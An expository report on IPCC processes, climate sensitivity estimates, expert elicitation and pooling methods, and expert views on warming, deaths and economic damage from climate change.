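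*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. The final versions were all longer, by 17% to 53%. In the summary it studied most closely, the team counted 886 revisions. The scientists made 598 of these before the approval meeting, in response to written comments, and these mostly improved clarity and rigour. The 288 made at the meeting were more often about policy relevance or adding examples. Mastrandrea and Field, who helped write the guidance note, also co-wrote this study, and the team itself classified the purpose of each revision.

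The exceptions were politically sensitive passages that delegates could not agree on. In the fifth assessment's summary on cutting emissions, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and charts that grouped countries' emissions by region or income were removed. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change was left out of a summary in 2023 after Saudi Arabia objected.

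Governments do not always succeed when they oppose a claim. *Changing climate change* describes how, at the 2013 approval meeting, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil resisted the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. The IPCC authors had expected this and prepared support for each sentence. The budget stayed in the summary, and Mach and colleagues found that the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275. Governments seem to affect what the summaries include much more than the numbers in them, so if a summary omits a claim, that is weak evidence that scientists doubt it.

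### Climate sensitivity in the fifth and sixth assessments

In 1979 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The group relied largely on the first two global climate models, one of which gave 2°C and the other 4°C. The IPCC's fourth assessment, in 2007, gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but the fifth, in 2013, returned to 1.5 to 4.5°C and gave no best estimate.

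Carbon Brief's *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out* (2020) explains why the range widened. Researchers had begun to estimate sensitivity from the warming observed so far, which gave best estimates of around 2°C, while climate models and studies of physical processes pointed to higher values. Because the new evidence conflicted with the old, it was reasonable for experts to become less certain.

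Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, tried to resolve the conflict by combining three kinds of evidence:

- physical processes, such as how clouds respond to warming
- the warming observed since the 19th century
- ancient climates, especially the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago

For each possible sensitivity S, they calculated how well it fits each kind of evidence and multiplied the results:

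probability of S ∝ prior(S) × fit to processes × fit to observed warming × fit to ancient climates

The prior is the weight each value gets before anyone considers the evidence. A value that fits one kind of evidence very badly ends up with a low probability even if it fits the others well.

A simplified calculation using two of the three lines of evidence shows why combining them helps. Sensitivity is F/λ, where F is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat Earth loses for each degree of warming. The process evidence gives a λ of 1.30 ± 0.44, and the observed warming gives 1.07 ± 0.55. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared error gives an average of 1.21 ± 0.34, which is more precise than either estimate and implies a sensitivity of about 3.3°C.

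This calculation also shows why high sensitivities are harder to rule out than low ones. The sensitivity falls to 2.6°C if λ is one standard error higher, but rises to 4.6°C if λ is one standard error lower.

Multiplying the fits is valid only if the kinds of evidence don't share errors. Sherwood and colleagues found one error that two kinds might share, because the pattern of warming across the oceans affects both clouds and the temperature record. Allowing for this error widened the 90% range from those two kinds alone only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. They also tested the effects of dropping each kind of evidence in turn and of using a prior that treated all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally plausible.

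| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Without physical processes | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
| Without observed warming | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without ancient climates | 2.6–4.6°C | 2.2–6.4°C |
| All evidence, different prior | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |

The lower limit barely changes. The true value could be below 1.5°C only if scientists had missed a strong cooling effect from clouds and overestimated both how much air pollution has masked warming and how warm the Earth was three million years ago. The upper limit is less secure because it depends heavily on evidence from ancient climates and on the choice of prior.

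The sixth assessment, published in 2021, gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the fifth assessment's. Its very likely range is 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence). The IPCC result does not independently confirm the similar result of Sherwood and colleagues, because the IPCC authors used that 2020 study and Piers Forster, one of its 25 authors, also led the IPCC chapter on sensitivity.

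### Low confidence is not low probability

The IPCC grades the likelihood of an outcome separately from its confidence in the basis for the estimate. When CNEOS gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, an impact was extremely unlikely on the IPCC's scale, but confidence in the calculation was high because astronomers understand orbits well and three centres had got similar results.

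The sixth assessment projects that if emissions are very high, sea level in 2100 will likely be 0.63 to 1.01 metres above its 1995–2014 average. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres can't be ruled out. Confidence is low because scientists poorly understand how quickly ice sheets can break up, a question for which the IPCC also used structured expert elicitation. Low confidence doesn't mean that a 2-metre rise is improbable, so a planner who ignored every low-confidence finding would be treating an unknown probability as zero.

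Medium confidence does not correspond to a 50% probability, or to any other particular probability. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC has medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, will not collapse abruptly before 2100. It also concludes that a collapse would very likely shift tropical rain belts and dry out Europe. Mastrandrea and colleagues had advised authors to grade a cause and its effects separately, because scientists may understand the consequences of an event much better than its probability.

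The sixth assessment calls such events "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". The name is misleading because the definition also includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known". The report mostly describes the effects of these outcomes without giving their probabilities. For example, its sea-level chart shows the possible rise from rapid ice loss as a separate dashed line outside the likely range. The report also describes the consequences of warming beyond the very likely range, which could happen even on a low-emissions path. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate expected deaths per year from these outcomes, as Harris did for asteroids.

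### Whether consensus writing understates the danger

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and scepticism, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They suspect that this tendency is stronger in groups that have to agree on a text.

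The best example is the fourth assessment's treatment of ice sheets. Parts of West Antarctica were changing much faster than models predicted, but the IPCC left any future acceleration in ice flow out of its projection that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. It noted the omission, but it could have published rough estimates of the effect or presented its total as a probable lower bound. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres. Sea level had risen by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, whereas the third assessment had predicted less than 2 mm a year.

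Brysse and colleagues interviewed scientists about their reasons. Several scientists who wrote the fourth assessment defended the ice-sheet decision as the best judgement possible at the time. But Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, thought that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were more severe than those the IPCC published. He said that people who cry wolf too often lose credibility. This happened to NASA scientists in 1992. They warned of a possible ozone hole over the Arctic, and when a mild winter prevented it, newspapers accused them of causing panic.

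The team also notes that in the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic. No industry was pressing them to play it down, which suggests political pressure is not the only cause of such caution.

Other cases don't fit the pattern. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first assessment predicted more warming than occurred and that later temperature projections were about right. A Skeptical Science article, *IPCC model global warming projections have done much better than you think* (dana1981, 2013), also defends the accuracy of the projections. The fourth assessment seriously overstated the risk when it said that the Himalayas could lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* links this mistake to later changes in IPCC procedures.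 The error was in the volume on impacts, whereas the least-drama argument draws mainly on the volume on physical science.

Estimates of climate sensitivity are also evidence against a general bias toward understatement. Brysse and colleagues mention a 2005 modelling experiment that gave sensitivities above 8°C a probability of nearly 5%, and note that the fourth assessment did little to explore what such values would mean. But the 2020 study put the top of its 90% range at 4.7°C, or 5.7°C with the less favourable prior, so the 2005 estimate now looks much too high. The sixth assessment then narrowed the likely range from both ends. The evidence for understatement is strong for sea level, where the IPCC left out a process it knew about but couldn't model. There are too few cases to show that its other estimates err in the same direction.

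### Inconsistent use and the seventh assessment

Authors don't always apply the scales in the same way, so "high confidence" in one chapter may not represent the same strength of evidence as it does in another. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood examined three special reports that the IPCC published between its fifth and sixth assessments and interviewed some of their authors. Janzwood found that the use of confidence terms had kept growing and that authors were still confused about how the three scales relate to one another. The confusion is understandable, because agreement is one component of confidence and a likelihood normally requires high confidence.

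Janzwood recommends clarifying the framework, and *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint, proposes a way to apply it to research on policies. As of late 2026, the IPCC does not appear to have replaced the 2010 note for its seventh assessment. Governments have spent much of their time on the schedule instead. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025) describes long disputes over the workplan and mixed results. The IPCC's special report on cities, planned for March 2027, may give an early sign of whether authors have changed how they use the terms.

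The seventh assessment will also use a narrower range of emissions scenarios. According to the Pacific news service PINA, IPCC chair Jim Skea said the highest emissions paths are no longer plausible, partly because of progress in clean energy. He cautioned that the range of projected temperatures may not narrow as much. Climate sensitivity remains uncertain under any emissions scenario.

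## How separate expert probabilities are elicited and combined

The IPCC publishes one graded finding for each question, so readers can't see how much the scientists behind it disagree. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure in which each expert gives separate probabilities. An analyst can then measure the disagreement and, if a decision needs a single figure, combine the answers. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer Granger Morgan warns against using the method as a cheap alternative to research, but governments often have to decide before the research is finished.

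Individual experts' ranges can differ considerably from a consensus range. In 2005, Morgan and others asked 24 specialists how strongly airborne particles cool the planet. Compared with the 90% range in the IPCC's fourth assessment, thirteen of the specialists' ranges extended to clearly stronger cooling and seven extended to weaker cooling. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a US Climate Change Science Program guide with Morgan as lead author, concludes that the IPCC may have been overconfident.

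### Choosing experts and asking for numbers

The organisers first choose a panel from all the relevant disciplines and schools of thought. They don't sample at random, because a single outlier may be right. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, put the minimum panel size at about six and found from experience that adding experts beyond 20 makes little difference.

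The organisers then define the quantity. "How much ice will Greenland lose?" is too vague because the answer depends on the date, the warming and the starting point. Experts can misunderstand even a careful definition. When Bamber and colleagues asked how much ice would flow into the sea, 4 of their 22 experts counted all of it, while the others counted only the part that raises sea level, which excludes ice that already displaces seawater. One of the four had a large weight in the final result, so the team corrected that expert's answers with an ice-sheet model. CCSP reports that confusion over a question can add at least as much uncertainty as the method used to ask for probabilities.

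Experts usually answer in quantiles. The 5th percentile is a value that the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, the 50th is the median, and the 95th has a 5% chance of being too low. Interviewers ask for the extremes first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The interviewer then names a value slightly beyond the expert's limit and asks how it could come about. If the expert can explain it, the expert considers widening the range.

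Training may also reduce overconfidence, but the evidence conflicts. CCSP found that warm-up quizzes have little if any effect. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) cites later work in which a few hours of training taught most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably. Some of that evidence comes from forecasting tournaments about near-term world events, so it may not apply to estimates for the year 2100.

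After the experts give their first answers, the organisers show them the results and let them revise. An analyst then turns each expert's three quantiles into a full probability distribution and may combine the distributions. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments* found that projections of Antarctic ice loss depended considerably on the shape assumed between and beyond the quantiles, particularly for extreme outcomes.

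Much of the procedure is based on convention. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the available methods and found that almost none of the choices in the procedure had much empirical support.

### Delphi rounds and Cooke's classical model

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions over two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. The experts then revise their estimates, which the organisers hope will converge. A newer variant, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), drops the aim of consensus. Participants argue openly about their first estimates, then submit final ones anonymously.

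Delphi is meant to improve the experts' answers, whereas Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights each expert's answers by how well that expert judges uncertainty. To measure this, the organisers mix the real questions with test questions from the experts' own field, such as how much mass Iceland's main glaciers gained or lost in a particular year. The organisers know the answers to the test questions or will soon learn them, but the experts are unlikely to remember them.

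The model gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, compares the expert's quantiles with the true values. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above it. With n test questions, the analyst calculates

G = 2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ are these expected shares and sᵢ are the observed ones. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a G at least this large by chance. Here are the approximate scores for four imaginary experts who each answer 16 questions:

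| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Very wide ranges | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Very overconfident | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.001 |

An expert who gives very wide ranges scores fairly well on accuracy, although ranges that wide may be useless. The second score, informativeness, corrects for this because it is higher for experts who concentrate their probability in a narrow part of the possible range. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by informativeness, and anyone whose accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight. With this cutoff, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they believe.

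Accuracy affects the result much more than informativeness does. Among the ice-sheet experts, accuracy scores varied by seven orders of magnitude and informativeness scores by less than a factor of three, so no expert could make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

### Morgan and Keith on climate sensitivity

Morgan and David Keith published an early climate elicitation in 1995. They asked 16 American climate scientists for full probability distributions of several quantities, including climate sensitivity, and asked how future research might change those distributions. They reported each expert's full range, 95% interval, middle half and best estimate separately so that readers could see the disagreements.

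All but one of the experts gave broadly similar distributions for climate sensitivity. They disagreed much more about how the temperature difference between the poles and the equator would change, and some disagreed about whether it would grow or shrink. The two quantities are closely related, but scientists had discussed sensitivity far more widely. The experts would have known the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C that Charney's group published in 1979, and they may have agreed on sensitivity partly because they stayed close to that range.

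Elicited probabilities may also understate experts' uncertainty, as *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* argues about elicitations of climate sensitivity.

### Bamber and colleagues on the ice sheets

In early 2018 Bamber and colleagues held two-day workshops with 13 experts in Washington and 9 near London. They chose active researchers with a balance of age, gender and specialism, and avoided inviting several people from the same research group. Nine other invitees declined, four because they could not attend and five because they did not want to.

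The experts estimated snowfall, meltwater runoff and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They gave estimates for four dates and for two levels of warming by 2100, 2°C and 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The team specified temperatures rather than emissions so that disagreement about climate sensitivity would not affect the answers. The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered them privately, and they also answered 16 test questions. On the second day they saw preliminary results, and few changed their answers.

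Only eight experts scored above the accuracy cutoff of 0.01, and the final result combines their distributions. The team then added published projections for the other causes of sea-level rise, mainly the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers. These are the results for 2100, in centimetres above the level in 2000:

| Warming | Source of the rise | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
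|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | Ice sheets only | 3 | 26 | 81 |
| 2°C | All causes | 36 | 69 | 126 |
| 5°C | Ice sheets only | 7 | 51 | 178 |
| 5°C | All causes | 62 | 111 | 238 |

At 5°C of warming, the 83rd percentile for the total rise is 174 cm and the 95th is 238 cm, so the chance of more than 2 metres is between 5% and 17%. This chance is conditional on 5°C of warming, and the experts did not judge how likely that is. The team recommends that coastal planners consider a rise of more than 2 metres. The IPCC's sixth assessment later included a low-confidence projection for very high emissions. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the 83rd percentile of that projection as 161 cm. This is close to 174 cm, but the two figures are not independent because the IPCC also drew on structured elicitation.

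The pooled distribution combines very different individual estimates. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the same answers for 5°C of warming. Among the eight experts who passed the test, one put the 95th percentile of sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone at just under 1 metre, and another put it at 2.1 metres. The two experts with the most weight, 58% between them, expected average rises of 43 cm and 79 cm.

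Kurowicka and colleagues also show how much the upper tail of the sea-level estimate depends on whether extreme events occur together. The experts had estimated, for example, the chance that Greenland's runoff would exceed its 95th percentile if its ice flow did. That chance would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but a very warm century could increase both. The estimated chance that the ice sheets would add more than 2 metres to sea level by 2100 was 1% when the analysts treated all the processes as unrelated, and 4.8% when they used the experts' estimates of how the processes were related.

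Of the 22 experts, 18 thought that outside forces such as human-caused warming largely or entirely explained the recent acceleration of ice loss in Greenland. They were more divided on West Antarctica, where 7 thought the cause was mostly natural variability, 7 gave more weight to outside forces and 8 gave the two equal weight.

Six years of research had also made experts less certain. A similar elicitation in 2012 had given a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, with about 3.5°C of warming. The 2018 range was slightly wider even at 2°C, and more than twice as wide at 5°C. Between the two elicitations, glaciologists had proposed new ways for ice to break up, including the collapse of tall ice cliffs.

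### Measures of disagreement and pooling rules

Suppose five experts put the probability of some disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The range, 0.1% to 30%, depends entirely on the two most extreme estimates. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the estimates, is 1% to 5% and is unaffected by those extremes. The standard deviation is about 13 percentage points, mostly because of the 30% estimate. For small probabilities, a ratio is often more informative. Here the highest estimate is 300 times the lowest.

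Three common pooling rules give very different results. The median is the middle answer, and the arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five. For the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The table also shows the results when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

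| Rule | Original answers | Highest raised from 30% to 60% | Lowest cut from 0.1% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.4% | 13.4% | 7.4% |

The arithmetic mean is defensible if each expert relies on a different theory, one of the theories is right and nobody knows which. A theory that has a one-in-five chance of being right and implies a probability of 30% adds 6 percentage points to the mean. The arithmetic mean also suits calculations of expected deaths, because if the experts agree on the death toll, averaging their five estimates of expected deaths gives the same answer as multiplying that toll by their average probability. However, one careless or alarmist expert can determine the result.

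The geometric mean of odds works better when the experts have different evidence and tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. If a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds also double, so it doesn't matter whether the experts update before or after their estimates are pooled. With the arithmetic mean, the pooled estimate would be 12.0% if the experts updated first and 13.8% if the analyst pooled first. But if one expert gives a probability of zero, the geometric method gives zero too, however strongly the others disagree.

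The median is a good choice when some participants may have misunderstood the question or exaggerated on purpose, but it doesn't reflect how worried the minority is. It also works badly for chains of events, as Beard and colleagues point out. Suppose three experts put the chance of a major crop failure at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would cause a famine at 90%, 10% and 50%. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of famine, but multiplying each expert's own estimates gives 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

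For a quantity such as sea level, analysts have to combine whole probability distributions. If one expert expects 10 to 20 cm and another expects 90 to 100 cm, averaging their limits gives 50 to 60 cm, which neither considers likely. Bamber and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities that the experts gave to each possible value, which preserves both views. CCSP often prefers not to combine the experts' estimates, and advises analysts to repeat the calculation with each expert's numbers and see whether the decision changes.

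### When agreement misleads

Averaging reduces errors only if the experts make different ones. If all their errors are equally large on average, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n experts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 22 experts are worth 1.9 independent experts, and even 1,000 are worth fewer than two.

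Shared data is one cause of correlation between experts' errors. The three centres that calculated the orbit of 2024 YR4 had the same observations, and their best estimates were all wrong in the same direction. Ice-sheet experts rely on the same satellite record, which in 2018 covered only about 25 years. If those years were unusual, the experts could all make the same error. Experts who trained in the same departments or use the same models may also overlook the same process.

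The choice of panel can make experts seem more united than they are. When the economist William Nordhaus elicited estimates of the damage from climate change, natural and social scientists differed systematically, so a panel drawn from only one group would have shown more agreement. People who decline to take part may also have different views from those who accept.

Social pressure can then narrow the differences further. Delphi's anonymous summaries protect people from a dominant colleague, but they still show everyone what the majority thinks. Beard and colleagues note that some participants may move towards the group to avoid spoiling a result, while others may cling to their first answer or split into opposing camps. An observer who sees only the final round can't tell whether people changed their minds because of good arguments. Organisers can help by publishing the first-round answers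 too.

In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to bays in New Zealand, experts became more consistent but less certain after working in groups, so discussion doesn't always make people overconfident.

Interviewers can also influence answers. David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that it could happen. He challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it couldn't and asked what properties such a disease would need. The experts then reached a reasonable consensus, with only one still calling it impossible. His questions may have corrected a failure of imagination, or the experts may have given in to a persistent interviewer. They refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations.

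### Evidence for and against performance weighting

Researchers have used Cooke's model in hundreds of panels. They check it by setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the weighted group's answers to the rest. Performance weights generally score better than equal weights on accuracy and informativeness combined. Equal weighting tends to be accurate too, but according to Bamber and colleagues, its 90% ranges are typically about twice as wide as those from the best weighting.

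These comparisons measure success only on questions with known answers, so they can't show that someone who accurately judges last year's glacier melt will also judge an ice sheet in 2100 well. CCSP reports that some decision scientists are not persuaded that anyone should weight experts this way. In an informal assessment, Beard and colleagues rate weighted averages as less rigorous than Delphi and similar methods, though they acknowledge that several studies found Cooke's model more accurate than a simple average. Neither side is neutral, since Cooke co-wrote both ice-sheet papers and Morgan, lead author of the CCSP guide, favours reporting experts separately.

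The choice of weights can matter a lot. In a pilot study before the 2018 workshops, nine experts judged how much the ice sheets would contribute to sea level by 2100 with 3°C of warming. The average was 62 cm with equal weights but 34 cm with performance weights, which relied on only two of the nine. In the 2018 study the difference was small. Kurowicka and colleagues treated the processes as unrelated and calculated averages for 5°C of warming of 62 cm with equal weights and 59 cm with performance weights.

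Analysts also have to choose the cutoff. The cutoff that gave the 2018 group its best score would again have left only two experts. Bamber and colleagues used a lower one so that both workshops would contribute, and the group's score barely fell. Removing any one expert or test question also had little effect on the group's scores. This suggests that the weighting was stable, although it can't show that the experts were right about 2100.

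### Why ice loss is easier to test than collapse

Glaciologists measure snowfall, melting and ice flow every year, so organisers can easily find test questions about the processes the experts have to predict. The main difference is that the test covers a few years and the forecast covers a century or more.

No similar measurements exist for the collapse of global civilization, which has never happened. Organisers could ask experts about famines, wars or failed harvests, but nobody knows whether skill at predicting those carries over to predicting collapse. A collapse would also involve farming, trade, politics and disease, and few people are experts in all of them. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics that have no such experts, which may include collapse.

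Forecasting skill also seems to decline for more distant events. In a large forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants outperformed professional intelligence analysts, but their advantage shrank significantly for events more than a year away. Beard and colleagues conclude that organisers can't calibrate experts on unprecedented catastrophes. They recommend wider use of Delphi and similar methods for such questions, because these methods have a good reputation for combining different disciplines and making judgements under uncertainty.

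Forecasts of rare events would be hard to test even if suitable questions existed. Suppose one expert gives each of 16 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening within a year, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If the first expert is right, there is an 85% chance that none happens. If the second is right, the chance is 98%. Either way, the organisers would probably see no disasters and learn almost nothing about which expert to trust.

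## How far experts agree on the harm from severe warming

Experts' estimates of the harm that severe warming would do differ far more than their estimates of how far temperatures will rise this century, which are fairly similar.

### How much warming experts expect

The IPCC projects the warming for each emissions path but doesn't estimate how probable each path is. Two surveys published in 2024 asked IPCC authors what they personally expected. One of them, *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues), collected answers from 211 authors, a response rate of 23%. Their median estimate of peak warming by 2100 was 2.7°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and 86% expected more than 2°C, including one who expected 10°C. Most (58%) put the chance of reaching 3°C by 2100 at 50% or higher.

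The Guardian ran the other survey and got replies from 380 of the 843 lead authors and review editors it contacted, according to EcoWatch. Almost 80% expected at least 2.5°C of warming and almost half expected at least 3°C, according to Carbon Brief's *World’s top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target*. Only 6% thought the world would meet the 1.5°C limit. Younger scientists were more pessimistic, with 52% of those under 50 expecting at least 3°C, compared with 38% of those over 50, according to the Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024).

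These expectations are close to projections of the warming that existing policies would cause. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' policies, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) both updated their projections in late 2026. Climate Action Tracker's projections are in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces UNEP's summary, and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) also reports UNEP's figures.

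| Assumption | Source | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | Climate Action Tracker | 2.7°C (2.2–3.4°C) |
| Current policies continue | Desdemona Despair, from UNEP | 2.8°C |
| Governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | Climate Action Tracker | 2.6°C (2.1–3.2°C) |
| Governments carry out their pledges | Deccan Chronicle, from UNEP | 2.6°C |
| Governments do everything they have announced | Climate Action Tracker | 1.9°C (1.5–2.4°C) |

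The two organisations' projections are not independent, because UNEP's report uses Climate Action Tracker's data from 2025. The surveyed authors' estimates may not have been independent of such projections either. When Wynes and colleagues published their results, the standard projection for existing policies was also 2.7°C, and some authors may have repeated a figure they had read instead of working out their own.

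Some of the authors' answers are hard to reconcile. The median author expected the world to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2075. In the IPCC's scenarios, that usually keeps warming below 2°C, yet most authors expected more. Wynes and colleagues suggest that authors may doubt the scenarios, expect a stronger response from the climate or have misunderstood the question. The authors also gave a median 50% chance of reaching 3°C, which is high given their median expectation of 2.7°C. The two answers are consistent only if the authors thought warming was more likely to be far above their best guess than far below it. They answered the questionnaire quickly, without the training and test questions that Cooke's method requires.

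The survey also asked authors to guess what their colleagues believed. The median guess, 2.7°C, was correct, but individuals tended to assume that others agreed with them. The correlation between an author's own expectation and their guess about colleagues was 0.62 for maximum warming and 0.72 for the chance of reaching 3°C. An author with an extreme view is therefore likely to think it is close to the average, so one scientist's account of what colleagues believe is weak evidence of their actual views.

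Expertise in climate science helps with only part of this forecast. Common Dreams quotes the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe as saying that future temperatures depend on people's decisions and that "We are not experts in that". Damon Matthews, a co-author of the survey, told the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability something similar. Specialists in reducing emissions might have an advantage, and they gave a lower median chance of reaching 3°C (40%) than specialists in the effects of warming (60%). But the two groups' estimates of maximum warming did not differ significantly.

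Events so far have supported the majority's view on the 1.5°C limit. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the world will inevitably exceed the limit, at least temporarily.

### From warming to deaths

The best-known estimate of deaths from climate change is 150,000 a year, which the epidemiologist Tony McMichael and others produced for the World Health Organization. According to Scientific American, this figure is for the year 2000 and is not a forecast. It covers deaths from malnutrition, diarrhoea, malaria and floods, and malnutrition accounted for about half.

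Nobody can tell from a death certificate whether a child would have survived in a cooler climate, so the researchers compared death rates. For each cause, they estimated how much higher the rate was in the climate of 2000 than it would have been in the average climate of 1961 to 1990. They then calculated

attributable deaths = deaths from the cause × (R − 1) / R

where R is the death rate in the actual climate divided by the rate in the earlier one. They attributed about 2.4% of diarrhoea to climate change. Diarrhoea killed roughly 2 million people a year at the time, so that small percentage came to nearly 50,000 deaths. The result is sensitive to R. If the true increase in the death rate was 1% and not 2.4%, the number of deaths would fall by more than half.

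The total left out deaths from heat, war and displacement. In 2014 WHO published a forecast of about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, which included heat:

| Cause | Additional deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Undernutrition in children | 95,000 |
| Malaria | 60,000 |
| Diarrhoea | 48,000 |
| Heat, among older people | 38,000 |

The forecast is higher than the estimate for 2000, but it covers different causes of death and a later period, so the difference doesn't measure how fast deaths are rising. Both figures also depend on assumptions about poverty and health care. If vaccines and clean water spread quickly, fewer people will die of malaria and diarrhoea, so warming will add fewer deaths from these diseases.

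More recent research suggests that WHO's figure for heat was too low. The Lancet Countdown, an international group that tracks the effects of climate change on health, estimated in 2025 that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Many of those deaths would have happened without climate change. In 2021 Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and others studied 732 places in 43 countries and attributed 37% of heat deaths there to human-caused warming. If that share held worldwide, warming would have caused about 200,000 heat deaths a year, more than WHO's total in 2000 for all the causes it counted. This is a rough calculation, because the two studies used different methods and the 732 places do not represent the world.

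Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the effects of climate change. Hot summers also killed Europeans before the planet warmed, so some of these deaths might have happened without climate change.

Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that changes in temperature would cause 83 million additional deaths by 2100, or about a million a year on average, if the planet warmed by about 4°C. He left out deaths from floods, failed harvests and war, and assumed much more warming than is expected under current policies.

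Researchers agree more on whether climate change is doing increasing harm to health than on how many deaths it causes in total. The Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report*, the work of 146 experts, concludes that the effects on health have grown over the past decade and calls for governments to treat climate change as a global health emergency. Its 54 indicators track separate dangers, and the experts can endorse them without agreeing on a total number of deaths.

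### Why economists and natural scientists differ on damage

Economists usually measure the harm from warming as lost output instead of deaths. For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), William Nordhaus surveyed 19 experts, including economists, other social scientists and natural scientists. He asked them all about the same amounts of warming, so that any disagreement would be about its consequences. For 3°C by 2090, their central estimates ranged from no loss to 21% of world output, with a median of about 2%. For 6°C by the same date, the range was 0.8% to 62%. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists.

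Each group was too small for the exact ratio to mean much. But the economist Robert Pindyck surveyed many more experts and reported in 2019 that climate scientists still expected costlier damage than economists did.

Economists and natural scientists differ partly because they count different things. Most economic output comes from factories, offices and shops, which work in almost any climate. Farming produces only about 4% of world output. If half of that were lost, food prices would soar and many people would starve, but a simple calculation based on farming's share of the economy would put the loss at only 2%. Economists can allow for this by estimating how much people would pay to avoid hunger. Natural scientists also tend to give more weight to the loss of species and ecosystems, which have no market price.

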